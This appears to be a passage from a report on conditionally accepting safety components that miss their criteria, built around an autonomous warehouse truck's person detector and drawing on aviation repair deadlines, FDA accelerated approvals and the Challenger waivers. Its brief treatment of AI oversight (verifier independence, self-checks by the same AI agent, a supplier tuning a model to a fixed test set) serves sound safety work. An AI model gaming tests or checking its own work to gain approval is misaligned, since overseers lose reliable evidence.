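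The further a component falls short of its criterion, the more of its errors the reviewer has to catch. The store's program missed its criterion so narrowly that its worker has to catch only about 14% of the misreads, even if the store calculates both bounds at 97.5% confidence. Catching 15 of 60 planted misreads would show this, so even a reviewer no better than the physicians with the patient messages could make up the shortfall. The same reviewer would not be nearly good enough for the truck, which needs a safeguard that catches about 72% of errors at that level of confidence.

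The worker's result holds only for the workload in the test. Someone who catches a quarter of the misreads at 200 drums a day may catch a much smaller share at 600. Srivastava wants the matter escalated when reviewers have more work than they can handle, because he does not regard a signal that nobody reviews as monitored. The store can enforce this most simply by holding unchecked drums at the entrance until a worker is free, even if a lorry has to wait.

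## Re-evaluation dates and shorter intervals

A safeguard that passed its test can become inadequate when the workload grows, the building changes or the supplier updates the model. The decision to accept the component may also have been wrong from the start. For both reasons, someone has to re-evaluate the component by a set date.

### Review dates, expiry dates and triggers

A review date is the day by which someone must look at the evidence again. An expiry date is the day on which the permission ends. A trigger is an event, such as a model update or an accident, that forces a re-evaluation before the scheduled date. An approval with only a review date is weak because the permission continues even if the review is missed.

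The re-evaluation date of a conditional acceptance is both a review date and an expiry date. If nobody has reached a decision by then, the permission lapses and use of the component must stop. Srivastava has the same default ("An expired authorization is no authorization").

He also dates each piece of evidence. A test result has a review-by date and may have a later hard expiry. After the review-by date, the result can support the existing permission only until a stated retest deadline, and it cannot support any expansion of it. Once the result expires, the criterion it supported becomes unresolved again. A permission may not outlast any evidence it depends on, so if the test of the truck's scanner expires in 60 days, the truck's permission must end by then, even if the detector's test is valid for a year.

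A lapse in permission needs some planning, because stopping a machine abruptly can hurt someone. Eide and Holt treat withdrawing permission and physically stopping the machine as separate steps. A robot that loses its permission while moving a patient first returns the patient to a supported position, then asks a qualified person to take over, and comes to a controlled stop if nobody does so in time. The truck should likewise set down its load before it parks. The operator can avoid most of the difficulty by having the permission end with a shift and forklift drivers ready for the next one. Without those drivers, a refusal to renew would halt the warehouse, which would put pressure on whoever had to decide.

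Srivastava's triggers for re-evaluation include a change to anything the evidence depends on, an incident or near miss, a breached limit, a drift in conditions and any expansion of authority. Eide and Holt want each permission to state how soon a re-evaluation must follow its trigger. They do not act on a single poor reading until a repeat reading or a check of its source confirms it, so that one faulty sensor does not end a permission. However, they restrict the robot immediately after an extreme reading.

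They also treat a change in the surroundings as a separate trigger, because old test results can stop applying even when the robot has not changed. If the change is gradual, they call for recertifying the robot or redrawing its area of use, but not for reducing its authority. That seems too lenient while the new tests are pending. If the warehouse replaces its lamps, nobody knows how often the detector misses people under the new ones, so the truck should stay out of the relit aisles until someone has measured it.

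A trigger works only if somebody notices the event. Workers may not report a near miss, and a supplier may change a model without telling anyone. But with only a re-evaluation date, the truck could keep running for weeks after a near miss, so a conditional acceptance needs both a date and a trigger.

### What a shorter interval changes

If the truck has its full 40 encounters a day and its true miss rate is at the upper bound of 0.0031, it will miss about 4 people in 30 days and about 46 in a year. A shorter interval therefore limits the harm a mistaken acceptance can do before someone reconsiders it.

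A worker who steps in front of the truck today faces the same risk whether the permission has a week or a year left to run. Twelve 30-day permissions renewed without question also expose workers to nearly as much risk as a one-year permission. Shorter intervals help only if the reviews can end in refusal.

A shorter interval also brings new evidence into the decision sooner, but less of it. The table shows how many misses to expect if the true miss rate equals the upper bound. It also shows how far that bound would fall if the truck missed nobody and the operator could add its encounters to the 2,000 trials.

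| Review after | Expected misses at the upper bound, 40 encounters a day | New upper bound after no misses | Expected misses at the upper bound, 4 encounters a day | New upper bound after no misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3.8 | 0.0020 | 0.4 | 0.0030 |
| 90 days | 11 | 0.0011 | 1.1 | 0.0027 |
| 180 days | 23 | 0.0007 | 2.3 | 0.0023 |
| 365 days | 46 | 0.0004 | 4.6 | 0.0018 |

At 40 encounters a day, a review after 30 days cannot show that the truck meets its miss-rate limit of 0.001, even if there are no further misses. Five further misses would bring the total to 7 in 3,200 encounters, which is enough to show that the truck fails the criterion. But a truck with a miss rate at the upper bound would miss five or more people in only about a third of such periods, so the first review would more often leave a bad detector in use than catch it.

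An early review is still useful for questions that don't need a large sample. The reviewer can check whether the truck meets 40 people a day or 80, whether the scanner still stops the truck for a dummy, and whether anyone has tampered with the speed limiter.

### When restriction delays the answer

The detector has two misses so far and needs about 4,300 more encounters without another to meet the criterion, for a total of about 6,300. That takes about 107 days at 40 encounters a day and almost three years at 4 a day.

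A cap on encounters can therefore conflict with an early re-evaluation. After 30 days at 4 encounters a day, the reviewer has 120 new encounters, and the upper bound has fallen from 0.0031 to 0.0030. The evidence has barely changed, so a month without a miss is no reason to renew the permission.

The cap also does not reduce the number of encounters needed to settle the question. A truck with a miss rate at the upper bound would miss about 13 people in 4,300 encounters, whether these took four months or three years, unless the operator stopped it sooner. Restrictions that make each encounter safer reduce the harm along the way, but they can limit the conditions the evidence covers. For example, a clean record at 0.5 metres per second does not show that the detector reports people in time at 2 metres per second.

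The operator can avoid the conflict by collecting evidence where the truck puts nobody at risk, for example in staged trials with dummies in a closed aisle. At 200 a day, 4,300 trials would take about three weeks, although staff would have to vary the clothing, posture and lighting so the trials don't repeat each other.

Another way is to run the detector without letting it control the vehicle. Eide and Holt use a similar arrangement, called shadow mode, for robots that are regaining a lost permission. The robot proposes its actions, and a person confirms each consequential one before it takes effect. The warehouse operator could mount the camera and detector on the forklifts that have taken over the other 36 daily encounters. The detector would then be tested on 40 people a day, but only 4 of them would depend on it. The results would count only if the forklifts' cameras, routes and speeds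 gave the detector much the same images as the truck's.

### Adding field results to test results

Adding the field encounters to the 2,000 trials makes sense only if both measure the same thing. The model, camera and confidence threshold must be the same. People must appear in about the same mix of places, postures and light, or the operator must re-weight the results. "Encounter" and "miss" must mean what they meant in the test. The operator must also count every encounter rather than rely on people's memory. Even then, repeated encounters with the same few workers provide less evidence than the same number of encounters with different people.

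Misses are also harder to count in the warehouse than in the test, where someone knew where the person stood. A miss in the warehouse goes unnoticed unless the scanner or a recording reveals it. If the operator relies on the scanner, which registers 90% of the people the detector misses, the required number of consecutive encounters without a recorded miss rises from 4,300 to about 4,800. If the operator counts only accidents, almost any detector will look good, because most people step aside.

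Leaving out the original test is legitimate if the supplier has replaced the model, since the old results describe a detector that is no longer in use. A fresh test would require only 2,995 encounters without a miss, or 75 days, because there would be no earlier misses to make up for. For the same detector, starting fresh amounts to repeating the test until the detector passes. A detector whose true miss rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but an almost 10% chance of passing at least one of two.

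Stopping as soon as the result looks good has a similar effect. Suppose another operator starts without any data and checks the total after about 3,000, 4,750 and 6,300 encounters, when a detector with 0, 1 or 2 misses, respectively, would pass. The operator accepts the detector if the upper bound is below the limit at any of these checks. A detector exactly at the limit then has a 9% chance of acceptance, although each bound is calculated at 95% confidence. More checks would raise that chance further.

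The truck's target of 4,300 has a milder form of this flaw, because the operator worked it out after seeing the two misses. An operator who always extended a 2,000-trial test by the number of trials needed to pass with no further misses would accept a detector at the limit about 7% of the time. To avoid this, the operator has to fix the number of encounters and the permitted number of misses before the first result, or divide the 5% among several planned checks. The operator can still check the misses every day and stop the truck if there are too many, because stopping early for bad results cannot lead to a wrong acceptance.

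### Which evidence survives a change

If every change to a system cancelled all the evidence about it, organisations would have a reason to postpone repairs or keep quiet about them. Srivastava's Evidence Validity Register is meant to limit how much evidence a change invalidates. For each test result, it lists the versions and conditions of the test, its date, its owner, and the parts of the system on which the result depends. It grades each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral, and that grade and the size of a change determine how the change affects the evidence.

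| The result's dependency on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the result still holds. A result marked for a retest can support the existing permission until a deadline, but it cannot support a new decision. An invalid result cannot support either, and its criterion becomes unresolved.

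For the truck, the detector's test depends critically on the model and the camera, and the scanner's test depends critically on the scanner and the brakes. The model is also relevant to the scanner's test, because the operator chose the forced misses to resemble the detector's. The measurement of the speed limiter depends on neither the model nor the scanner. A major update to the model therefore invalidates the detector's test and requires a new test of the scanner, but the speed measurement remains valid. A new scanner would not invalidate the detector's test.

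The register only shows that the permission is due for review, and a person must still decide whether it stands. After a major model update, the truck should stop until that person has decided. The scanner was good enough alongside a detector that misses at most a few people in a thousand, but nobody yet knows how many the new version of the detector misses. If the operator assumed nothing about the new version, the scanner alone would have to catch 99.9% of the people in the truck's path.

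The method depends on people listing the dependencies correctly. If a result has no listed dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest, but one forgotten dependency in an otherwise complete list is easy to overlook. The register also does not add up small changes. Twenty patches could change a system substantially without affecting any result for which the changed part is only relevant, so Srivastava leaves each organisation to set a cumulative limit.

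Its labels for the size of a change also suit conventional software better than trained models. Retraining on even a few hundred new images can alter any of the model's answers, so it should count as a major change until tests show otherwise.

### How long a permission should last

Srivastava also limits the permission itself, depending on how serious the harm could be and how good the evidence is. These limits are illustrative and have no empirical basis.

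| Typical case | Retest of safeguards | Longest permission |
|---|---|---|
| High or severe harm, with weak safeguards, old or unresolved evidence, or detection that may come too late | Monthly | 90 days |
| High or severe harm, with verified safeguards, current evidence and fast detection | Quarterly | 180 days |
| Moderate harm | Every six months | 365 days |
| Low harm | Yearly | 365 days |

Moderate harm moves up to the 180-day limit if many people are exposed and the safeguards or evidence are weak. The truck belongs in the top row because a collision could be severe and its criterion is unresolved. Its permission could therefore last at most 90 days. At 40 people a day, the truck would encounter 3,600 people in that time, 700 fewer than it needs. Even with no failures, the upper bound would be 0.0011. The operator would have to let the permission lapse or renew it at least once with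 the criterion still unresolved.

A better interval would be based on two figures specific to the truck: how long the operator could tolerate a detector at the upper bound, given what the scanner catches, and how long it takes to collect enough evidence to change the decision. If collecting the evidence takes longer than the operator can tolerate, the operator needs a faster source of evidence or a stronger safeguard, because a longer permission would only hide the problem.

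### Models that change faster than the calendar

If the supplier replaces the detector's model every 30 days, each version encounters 1,200 people. Even if a version misses no one, the upper bound on its miss rate is 0.0025. Field results could therefore never show that any version meets the criterion, and the operator cannot combine results across versions without some reason to believe that they miss people equally often.

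The operator could freeze the model until the re-evaluation date. This is simple if the model runs on the truck. A model that runs on the supplier's servers may change without notice, so the contract has to guarantee a fixed version, and the truck should not start unless that version is the approved one. Freezing the model may also delay the repair of a fault that endangers someone.

If the operator wants the updates, it needs tests that finish within days, such as a large set of recorded encounters that every version must pass before it drives. The set should include every known miss. Eide and Holt similarly require the next certification to include each confirmed failure. But a supplier may tune the model to a set that never changes, so part of the set should be new each time.

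Some models keep learning while in use, so there is no stable version to freeze. For these, Eide and Holt propose comparing the system with a pre-approved range of changes, an idea they take from medical device regulation. Changes within the range need no new decision, while a change outside it triggers one. The re-evaluation date is then used to judge the range itself, for instance by checking whether approved changes have made the detector worse. The proposal has not been trialled, and the main difficulty is defining a range of behaviour for a model whose behaviour nobody can fully specify.

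### Repair deadlines for aircraft

Aviation rules routinely allow aircraft to fly with faulty equipment until a set date. A minimum equipment list names the items that may be out of order during a flight, the conditions that then apply and the time allowed for repair. For example, an aircraft can fly without its de-icing equipment if it stays out of icing conditions, or without a landing light if it flies only by day. The list never includes wings or engines. The FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), a circular from the American aviation regulator, describes four repair categories.

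| Category | Time allowed for repair | Extension the airline may grant itself |
|---|---|---|
| A | As stated for the item | None |
| B | 3 days | One, of at most 3 days |
| C | 10 days | One, of at most 10 days |
| D | 120 days | None |

The count starts on the day after discovery. If a pilot records a category B fault at 10 a.m. on 26 January, mechanics have until the end of 29 January to repair it. If they miss that deadline, the aircraft may not fly until they repair the fault. Nobody has to decide to ground it, because an aircraft with a broken item is not airworthy unless it meets the terms of the list.

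An airline that extends a repair time should tell the FAA within 24 hours, and the FAA can withdraw the privilege of extending repair times if the airline abuses it. Any further extension needs the FAA's consent, so without it an airline can fly with a category B fault for at most 6 days and a category C fault for at most 20. Supervisors have to review the reason for each delay and the expected date of repair, and the airline must plan for the parts and staff. An FAA notice (2020) also forbids airlines to extend these intervals under a separate permission to adjust maintenance schedules.

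The short deadlines would not suit most AI components. A mechanic can replace a broken lamp within three days, but no one can promise that a retrained detector will meet its criterion in that time. The default and the limits on extensions are easier to copy, and so is the practice of deciding which faults are tolerable before any of them occurs. Before its test, when it did not yet have a truck standing idle, the warehouse operator could have written down which shortfalls it would tolerate, with which safeguards and for how long.

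The circular is evidence of a sensible design but not of compliance, because it sets out the rules without reporting how often airlines follow them.

### Deadlines for cancer drugs

Medicine has better data on whether people keep such dates. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases based on an early measure, such as the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial to verify that the drug helps patients. This resembles conditionally accepting a component with an unresolved criterion, though a patient who takes the drug may have no better alternative.

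Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, followed all 167 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 1992 to 2022, counting each use of a drug separately.

| Status in August 2024 | Approvals | Median time to the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 102 (61%) | 3.1 years |
| Withdrawn | 31 (19%) | 3.8 years |
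| Still open | 34 (20%) | No decision yet |

The medians exclude the open cases, some of which may take much longer. Of the 31 withdrawals, 12 were for lack of benefit, 10 for concerns about safety or effectiveness, and 9 because the confirmatory evidence never arrived.

A drug can convert to regular approval without evidence that patients live longer or feel better. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, examined the confirmatory trials behind the 102 conversions. Only 34 showed longer survival. Of the 35 that reported on quality of life, 14 showed an improvement. Axios' *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit* (2024) describes a study of 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, in which 63% became regular approvals but only 43% showed longer survival or better quality of life. At least one in five therefore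 became regular without showing either. Some of these drugs may still be worthwhile, for instance by delaying the growth of a tumour, but the review did not settle whether patients live longer or feel better, which mattered most to them.

The FDA's deadlines for confirmatory trials were generous, and manufacturers often missed them. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* reports a median deadline of 49 months for 38 drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2017. Of the 16 drugs that had not been converted to regular approval, 9 had unfinished trials and 3 had trials that had ended without reported results.

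*Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* covers cancer drugs conditionally approved on the basis of trials without a comparison group. In the United States, 18 of the 67 drugs still awaiting confirmation (27%) were past their deadline, compared with 4 of 78 (5%) in China. The paper also counts 23 US withdrawals of such drugs, which took 5.0 years on average (range 1.3 to 10.1).

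### What makes renewal automatic

The two systems have opposite defaults. If nobody acts after the deadline, an aircraft stays on the ground but a drug stays on sale. Tibau and colleagues call the withdrawal process cumbersome and note that drugs have remained available for months or even years after a failed trial. The two systems differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove that the default explains these delays. But the default plausibly contributes, because the manufacturer can keep selling the drug until the regulator acts to stop it.

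Delay is also more likely when nobody has begun to collect the evidence. The median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already under way at accelerated approval and 7.3 years if it was not. Tibau and colleagues found that the corresponding times to conversion were 2.8 and 5.6 years. Manufacturers may have started trials earlier for their more promising drugs, which could explain part of the difference. A December 2022 law lets the FDA require the trial to be under way before approval.

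Late evidence may also be a bad sign. Drugs whose trials showed longer survival reached regular approval after a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 years for the others. An organisation considering an extension should therefore treat a missed deadline as a possible warning, because a supplier whose promised test results are four months late may have had trouble producing good ones.

Speed also depends on whether the authority enforces its conditions. Of the 31 withdrawals, 24 came in the last five years of a programme that began in 1992. According to Axios, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years over the decade to 2023, but the time to full approval rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years.

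Even if a permission expires by default, someone can still renew it routinely without new evidence. Reviewers then treat each uneventful period as a reason to renew again, as NASA did with its repeated waivers before the Challenger accident. Limiting extensions helps, as does stating in writing what evidence the next permission will require.

For the truck, the operator could grant 90 days and allow one 90-day extension. At 40 encounters a day, the total would then reach about 9,200, including the 2,000 trials. That is enough to meet the criterion with up to 4 misses, 2 more than now, provided the recordings reveal every miss. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.0002 would have about an 82% chance of passing, compared with 42% if it had to get through 4,300 encounters without a miss.

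The longer plan gives a good detector a better chance of passing, but it could expose workers to 23 misses by a bad one, so it is acceptable only if the scanner has passed its own test. The operator would use the day-90 review only to stop a bad truck, not to approve a promising one early. Someone other than the warehouse manager would decide whether to extend the permission. An electronic key that expires with the permission would keep the truck from starting on day 181. If the total had reached 5 misses by then, the forklift drivers would take over the truck's aisles.

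## Why conditional acceptance must be written down

The operator has now chosen a laser scanner as a safeguard, a date on which the truck's permission ends, and a number of misses that would end it sooner. If the people responsible settle this in a meeting and write nothing down, the truck that starts work the next morning will look the same as one whose detector met its criterion.

The case for a written record depends on four claims. A component that fails a criterion still fails it after being accepted. People can follow only the conditions they know about. No one will enforce a deadline unless someone is responsible for it. People who later see the component in use tend to assume that it passed its tests. The space shuttle boosters are a good test of these claims because NASA and its contractor flew them with a known defect for more than four years and at first kept little record of accepting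 it.

### Acceptance without a record

The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven on 28 January 1986, traced the accident to the joints of the solid rocket boosters. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. The second ring was a backup for the first. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to damage the rings at all.

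On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded one of the rings by 0.053 inches. Nobody reported this at the top-level review before the next flight, and staff at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, did not enter it in their problem-tracking system. By March 1984, after more damage, engineers had calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in the laboratory. Marshall concluded that the damage was no reason to hold back launches. The standard had changed from allowing no damage to allowing damage with a safety margin of about 5%, although the joint still did not work as its designers intended. In April 1985 a ring in a different joint, at the booster's nozzle, lost 0.171 inches and never sealed.

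Conditions have to be written down, even if they take effect without anyone knowing about them. A mechanic who does not know why a warehouse truck has a speed limiter may raise its setting to clear a backlog. At NASA, some of the people who could have objected did not know that the backup ring was unreliable. John Young, the chief astronaut, called it "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about". NASA's chief engineer said he would have insisted on a design change if he had known in 1982. Both men spoke after the accident, when this was easy to say, but neither could have objected to a defect he did not know about.

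A deadline needs a consequence for missing it, as well as a person responsible for meeting it. In April 1984 NASA's deputy administrator sent the booster project's manager a written order for a formal review of how the joints were sealed, due on 30 May. Thiokol sent a plan in May, but the full answer did not come until 19 August 1985. Missing the deadline did not stop any work or have consequences for anyone, and there were eight shuttle flights in the meantime.

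The joints also show how one approval becomes a reason for the next. In 1980 a NASA committee criticised the testing of the joints and asked for full-scale tests. NASA replied that existing and planned tests were enough, and the committee accepted this. The committee's report also stated, based on a telephone call, that the second ring did not have to serve as a backup. The booster project's former manager testified that it did have to, and that he did not know who had been on the call. Three years later a senior official, Michael Weeks, signed a waiver of the shuttle's backup requirement for these joints. He told the Commission that he had relied on the 1980 review.

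Thiokol also justified keeping the design by pointing to the Titan, an older rocket with similar joints and an excellent record. That record was weak evidence for the shuttle's joints because the Titan's insulation fitted tightly enough to protect its ring from the full gas pressure, which the shuttle's rings had to withstand.

### What the record must contain

| Entry | What to write | What can go wrong without it |
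|---|---|---|
| Component and use | The exact version, the place and the task | Someone applies the permission to a new model or another site |
| Criterion and result | The criterion as it stood before the test, all trials and failures, and whether it is refuted or unresolved | Readers cannot tell a narrow shortfall from a large one |
| Reason for accepting | Why use is better than waiting, and what the approver assumes | Nobody notices when the reason no longer holds |
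| Measures | What each one does, what enforces it and the evidence that it works | Someone removes a necessary safeguard or relies on an untested one |
| Residual risk | An upper bound, or a statement that nobody can estimate it | The approver does not know what they are accepting |
| Date and triggers | The day the permission ends and the events that end it sooner | Use continues by habit |
| Approver | Name, authority, and any disagreement from the evaluators | Nobody answers for the decision, and doubts disappear |
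| Consequence of a lapse | What stops, who stops it and who takes over the work | People keep the component running because they have no alternative |

The result has to include the trials without a failure, because a list of failures alone cannot show whether the failure rate changes with conditions. On the evening before Challenger's launch, with freezing weather forecast, managers looked at the temperatures of earlier flights with damaged O-rings. Damage had occurred at temperatures from 53 to 75 degrees Fahrenheit, which suggested no pattern. The Commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights, and found damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above and on all 4 flights at 63 degrees or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would have been about 1 in 300. The evidence is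 somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because the Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data.

Approvers are most likely to leave out their reason for accepting, because it seems obvious to them when they sign. Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle programme in 1983, approved the waiver of the backup requirement on the assumption that the second ring would work except when the parts fitted together badly. This assumption appeared in neither the waiver nor the official list of critical parts. Engineers at Marshall disagreed with Thiokol's calculations of how far the joint opened under pressure, and could have challenged Lunney's assumption if he had written it down.

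A record should also include the evidence against accepting the component. Koch's gates list rejected and outdated evidence alongside the evidence they admitted, and he does not let one passing test outweigh a failure on the same claim. If the scanner stopped the truck in time on Monday but failed to stop it on Tuesday, the scanner's file should include both results.

### A record for the truck

Suppose the engineers remount the scanner, and the truck then stops in time in 90 of 100 forced misses. At 97.5% confidence, the scanner catches at least 82% of the people the detector misses, more than the required 72%. The operator's record could look like this.

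| Entry | Truck 1, person detector |
|---|---|
| Component and use | Model version 4.2, on the routes used in the test, at up to 2 metres per second |
| Criterion | At most 1 miss in 1,000 encounters, at 95% confidence |
| Result | 2 misses in 2,000 trials; bounds 0.0002 and 0.0031; **unresolved** |
| Verdict | Conditionally accepted; criterion **waived** until the date below |
| Reason | The scanner keeps the risk within the limit while the operator collects up to 7,200 more encounters |
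| Measures | Laser scanner with its own brake circuit: 90 stops in 100 forced misses, confirmed by an outside laboratory. Speed limiter in the drive: locked and measured |
| Residual risk | At most 0.00064 uncaught misses per encounter, or about 2.3 in 90 days. Any of them could cause a serious injury. Assumes that forced misses resemble real ones |
| Dates | 1 March to 29 May; one extension possible, to 27 August |
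| Triggers | New model, camera, scanner, brakes or lighting; a collision or near miss; a failed monthly drill with a dummy; a fifth miss, counting the two in the test |
| Approver | Head of safety (name and signature). The test engineer disagrees on one point: staff who review the recordings may overlook misses |
| If it lapses | The truck's key stops working at the end of the shift. Forklift drivers take over its routes. Only a new record can restart it |

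The residual risk entry most deserves the approver's attention. The detector's miss rate has an upper bound of 0.0036 at 97.5% confidence, and the scanner may let through up to 18% of those misses, which gives a combined miss rate of up to 0.00064 per encounter. At 40 encounters a day, that is about two people in 90 days whom neither safeguard notices in time. This is within the operator's limit, but an approver would find it easier to sign a record that said only that than one that also gave the number of people.

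Most workers do not need the whole table. A plate on the truck could show where it may drive, when its permission ends, whom to call, and that its detector has not yet met its safety criterion.

### Why the result reads "waived"

The truck's record needs "unresolved" beside Koch's label "waived", because "waived" covers every kind of exception and could also describe a detector that had missed 9 people. Srivastava similarly keeps the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the decision in three separate records, so that a favourable decision cannot be mistaken for a favourable test result.

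A record that says only "passed" is most harmful when someone reuses it. If the company's second warehouse found "passed" in the files and bought the same detector for trucks without a laser scanner, its workers would face, at the upper bounds, more than five times as many uncaught misses per encounter. The purchasing department may also count the pass in the supplier's favour the next time it buys a detector.

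A safety label can stay in use for years after it stops being accurate. Until December 1982 Marshall classed the booster joint as 1R, meaning that a failure could be fatal but there was a backup. It then dropped the R because the backup was unreliable. According to the Commission, several documents at Marshall and Thiokol still used 1R long afterwards.

A fixed set of verdicts also prevents misunderstandings. On the morning of the Challenger launch, ice covered parts of the launch tower, and Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, worried that it might damage the vehicle. A Rockwell vice president testified that he had told NASA his company could not assure that it was safe to fly. NASA's mission manager remembered him describing a small additional risk and not asking for a delay. The Commission found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous, but also criticised NASA for seeming to demand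 proof that the launch was unsafe. The ice did not cause the accident, but a form with the choices "accept", "conditionally accept" and "reject" would have forced Rockwell to choose one.

### Why the evaluator should not approve

An evaluator who also approves the component has to decide both what the test shows and whether the company can accept the result. The second decision can easily affect the first. If the test engineer knew that a third miss would idle the truck and that she would have to tell the warehouse manager, she might look harder for reasons to exclude that trial. She can report three misses more freely if somebody else decides what to do about them.

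The booster project had no such separation. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed it at Marshall from late 1982, told the Commission that he had decided to restrict launches after the 1985 nozzle damage and that he had ultimate responsibility for waiving that restriction. His project therefore judged the new damage, and he decided whether the damage mattered enough to delay his own project.

Koch describes five degrees of independence. The first and lowest is a check by the same AI agent in the same session. The second is a check in a fresh session, and the third is a check by a separate verifier with protected test material. The fourth is a check by an authenticated person who cannot change the product, the policy or the criteria, and the fifth is a check by a separate qualified person, team or organisation. Asking a second AI model, or the same one with a different prompt, does not reach the fourth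 or fifth degree. The truck's head of safety reaches the fourth only if she cannot edit the test data or the limit of 1 in 1,000.

An approver who is separate from the evaluator usually knows less and may overrule sound advice. On the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended in writing that NASA not launch below 53°F. Their managers reversed the recommendation while the engineers continued to object, and the officials who gave the final approval heard of neither the recommendation nor the objections. The record should therefore include the evaluators' disagreement in their own words, and nobody between them and the approver should be able to delete it.

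### Six waivers that nobody above Marshall knew about

Written waivers did not prevent the loss of Challenger. In June 1985 engineers took apart the nozzle joint from the April flight and found that the first O-ring had never sealed and that gas had eroded 0.032 inches of the second, the only remaining seal. Mulloy and a Marshall committee then imposed a launch constraint. Under Marshall's definition, a constraint stays in force until someone has fixed the problem or shown that it will not occur on the next flight. Mulloy waived it for each of the next six flights, and then for Challenger's final flight. By his own account, he did this by presenting the latest data at each flight review and checking that they were within earlier experience.

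The Commission established that Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, the two officials who ran the shuttle programme above Marshall, did not know about the launch constraint or the six waivers. NASA's rules required project staff to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level. Thiokol's witnesses also said they had not known of the constraint, although letters from their company cited the number of the report that contained it. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone, but the papers for Challenger's readiness reviews, which were several inches thick, did not mention the O-ring problems.

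The tracking system made matters worse. In December 1985 someone at Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem while its engineers were still trying to solve it. When asked why, the engineer who had drafted the request replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he had rejected the proposal, but on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, staff entered the problem as closed. He blamed this error for the constraint's absence from the launch review. The error can be only part of the explanation, because the main review had taken place on 15 January. Staff had, however, noted Thiokol's request in the system before that review.

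On 19 August 1985 Marshall and Thiokol gave NASA's headquarters a detailed history of the damage. They called the lack of a good backup in the joints between segments "most critical", but recommended further flights if every joint passed a leak test at 200 pounds per square inch. The test was a doubtful safeguard because its air pressure could blow holes in the putty that protected the rings, and hot gas then came through those holes. One of the first nine flights, tested at lower pressures, had damage in these joints. After Marshall raised the pressure to 200, more than half of later flights did. Engineers at both organisations knew of the connection but kept the higher pressure, because at a lower one the putty could hide a leaking ring.

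It is therefore uncertain how much a reader of the waivers would have learned. The constraint followed damage to a nozzle joint. Challenger's fatal leak was in a joint between segments, and the problem report for those joints noted no constraint. The Commission considered it highly unlikely that officials who knew all the facts would have launched. Nobody can test that judgement, but someone who had read about the damage would at least have had a reason to ask how freezing weather affects rubber.

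To keep the record from going unread, the operator could require people to respond to it. For example, the truck's key could work only after the approver, the shift managers and the maintenance supervisor have each confirmed the conditions. At each renewal, they would confirm the conditions again and see every miss since the first test.

### Normalised deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that Marshall's managers had mostly followed the rules. Each time the rings showed unexpected damage, engineers analysed it, found a margin and judged the risk acceptable, until damage no longer seemed unexpected. She called this the normalisation of deviance. On her account, the waivers were an ordinary part of NASA's procedure, which suggests that having a procedure for waivers is not enough.

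Her critics think this understates power and pressure. The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that she had substituted culture for power. NASA was aiming for 24 flights a year, and an official who stopped one had to answer for the delay. Weeks signed the 1983 waiver a week before a launch. Two NASA managers told the Commission that its purpose was to let that flight go ahead, but Weeks denied this. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an article on the website of the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, cites the account of Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who opposed the launch. He describes untruthful behaviour at NASA and Thiokol in the days and months after the accident. This suggests that people there had something to hide, although what they did afterwards is weak evidence of their earlier motives.

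Both explanations are plausible, and they call for different entries in a record. To counter gradual drift, every renewal should repeat the original criterion and list the extensions so far, so that the reader compares the component with the first standard rather than last month's. The record should also include an approver whose bonus does not depend on the schedule, and a place for the evaluators to disagree, to counter pressure.

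### Whether the approver understands the risk

A signature shows that someone approved the record, but not that they understood it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that this gap is growing. Writing a good safety case used to require understanding the system, so the document was evidence that somebody did, but an AI system can now produce a coherent safety case that nobody understands.

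They propose that the decision-maker write a Personal Understanding Statement, claiming to understand enough to make this decision and giving evidence for that claim. The statement covers the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision itself and the choice of how to frame it. The decision-maker should be able to reason through each of these, explain it, predict how it would change, challenge it and say how it might need revising.

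| Ability | A question for the truck's approver |
|---|---|
| Reason | Why does a detector with an observed miss rate of 1 in 1,000 not meet a limit of 1 in 1,000? |
| Explain | How would you describe the remaining risk to a worker in the aisle? |
| Predict | What happens if the scanner catches only 60% of misses? |
| Challenge | What might make the detector and the scanner miss the same person? |
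| Revise | Which result would make you withdraw the permission tomorrow? |

The answer to the prediction question is up to 0.0014 uncaught misses per encounter, which is above the limit. An approver who cannot work this out, or at least say whether the risk would still be acceptable, is trusting the test engineer's conclusion without knowing what it depends on.

Such trust can be reasonable. Barrett and colleagues allow decision-makers to rely on experts for parts they cannot reconstruct, provided that they state why the trust is justified, what they do not understand, and whether the decision depends on it. The head of safety need not know how the laser measures distance, because the forced misses tested the result. But if she does not know how staff count misses in the recordings, she has to find out, because the decision about the truck depends on that count.

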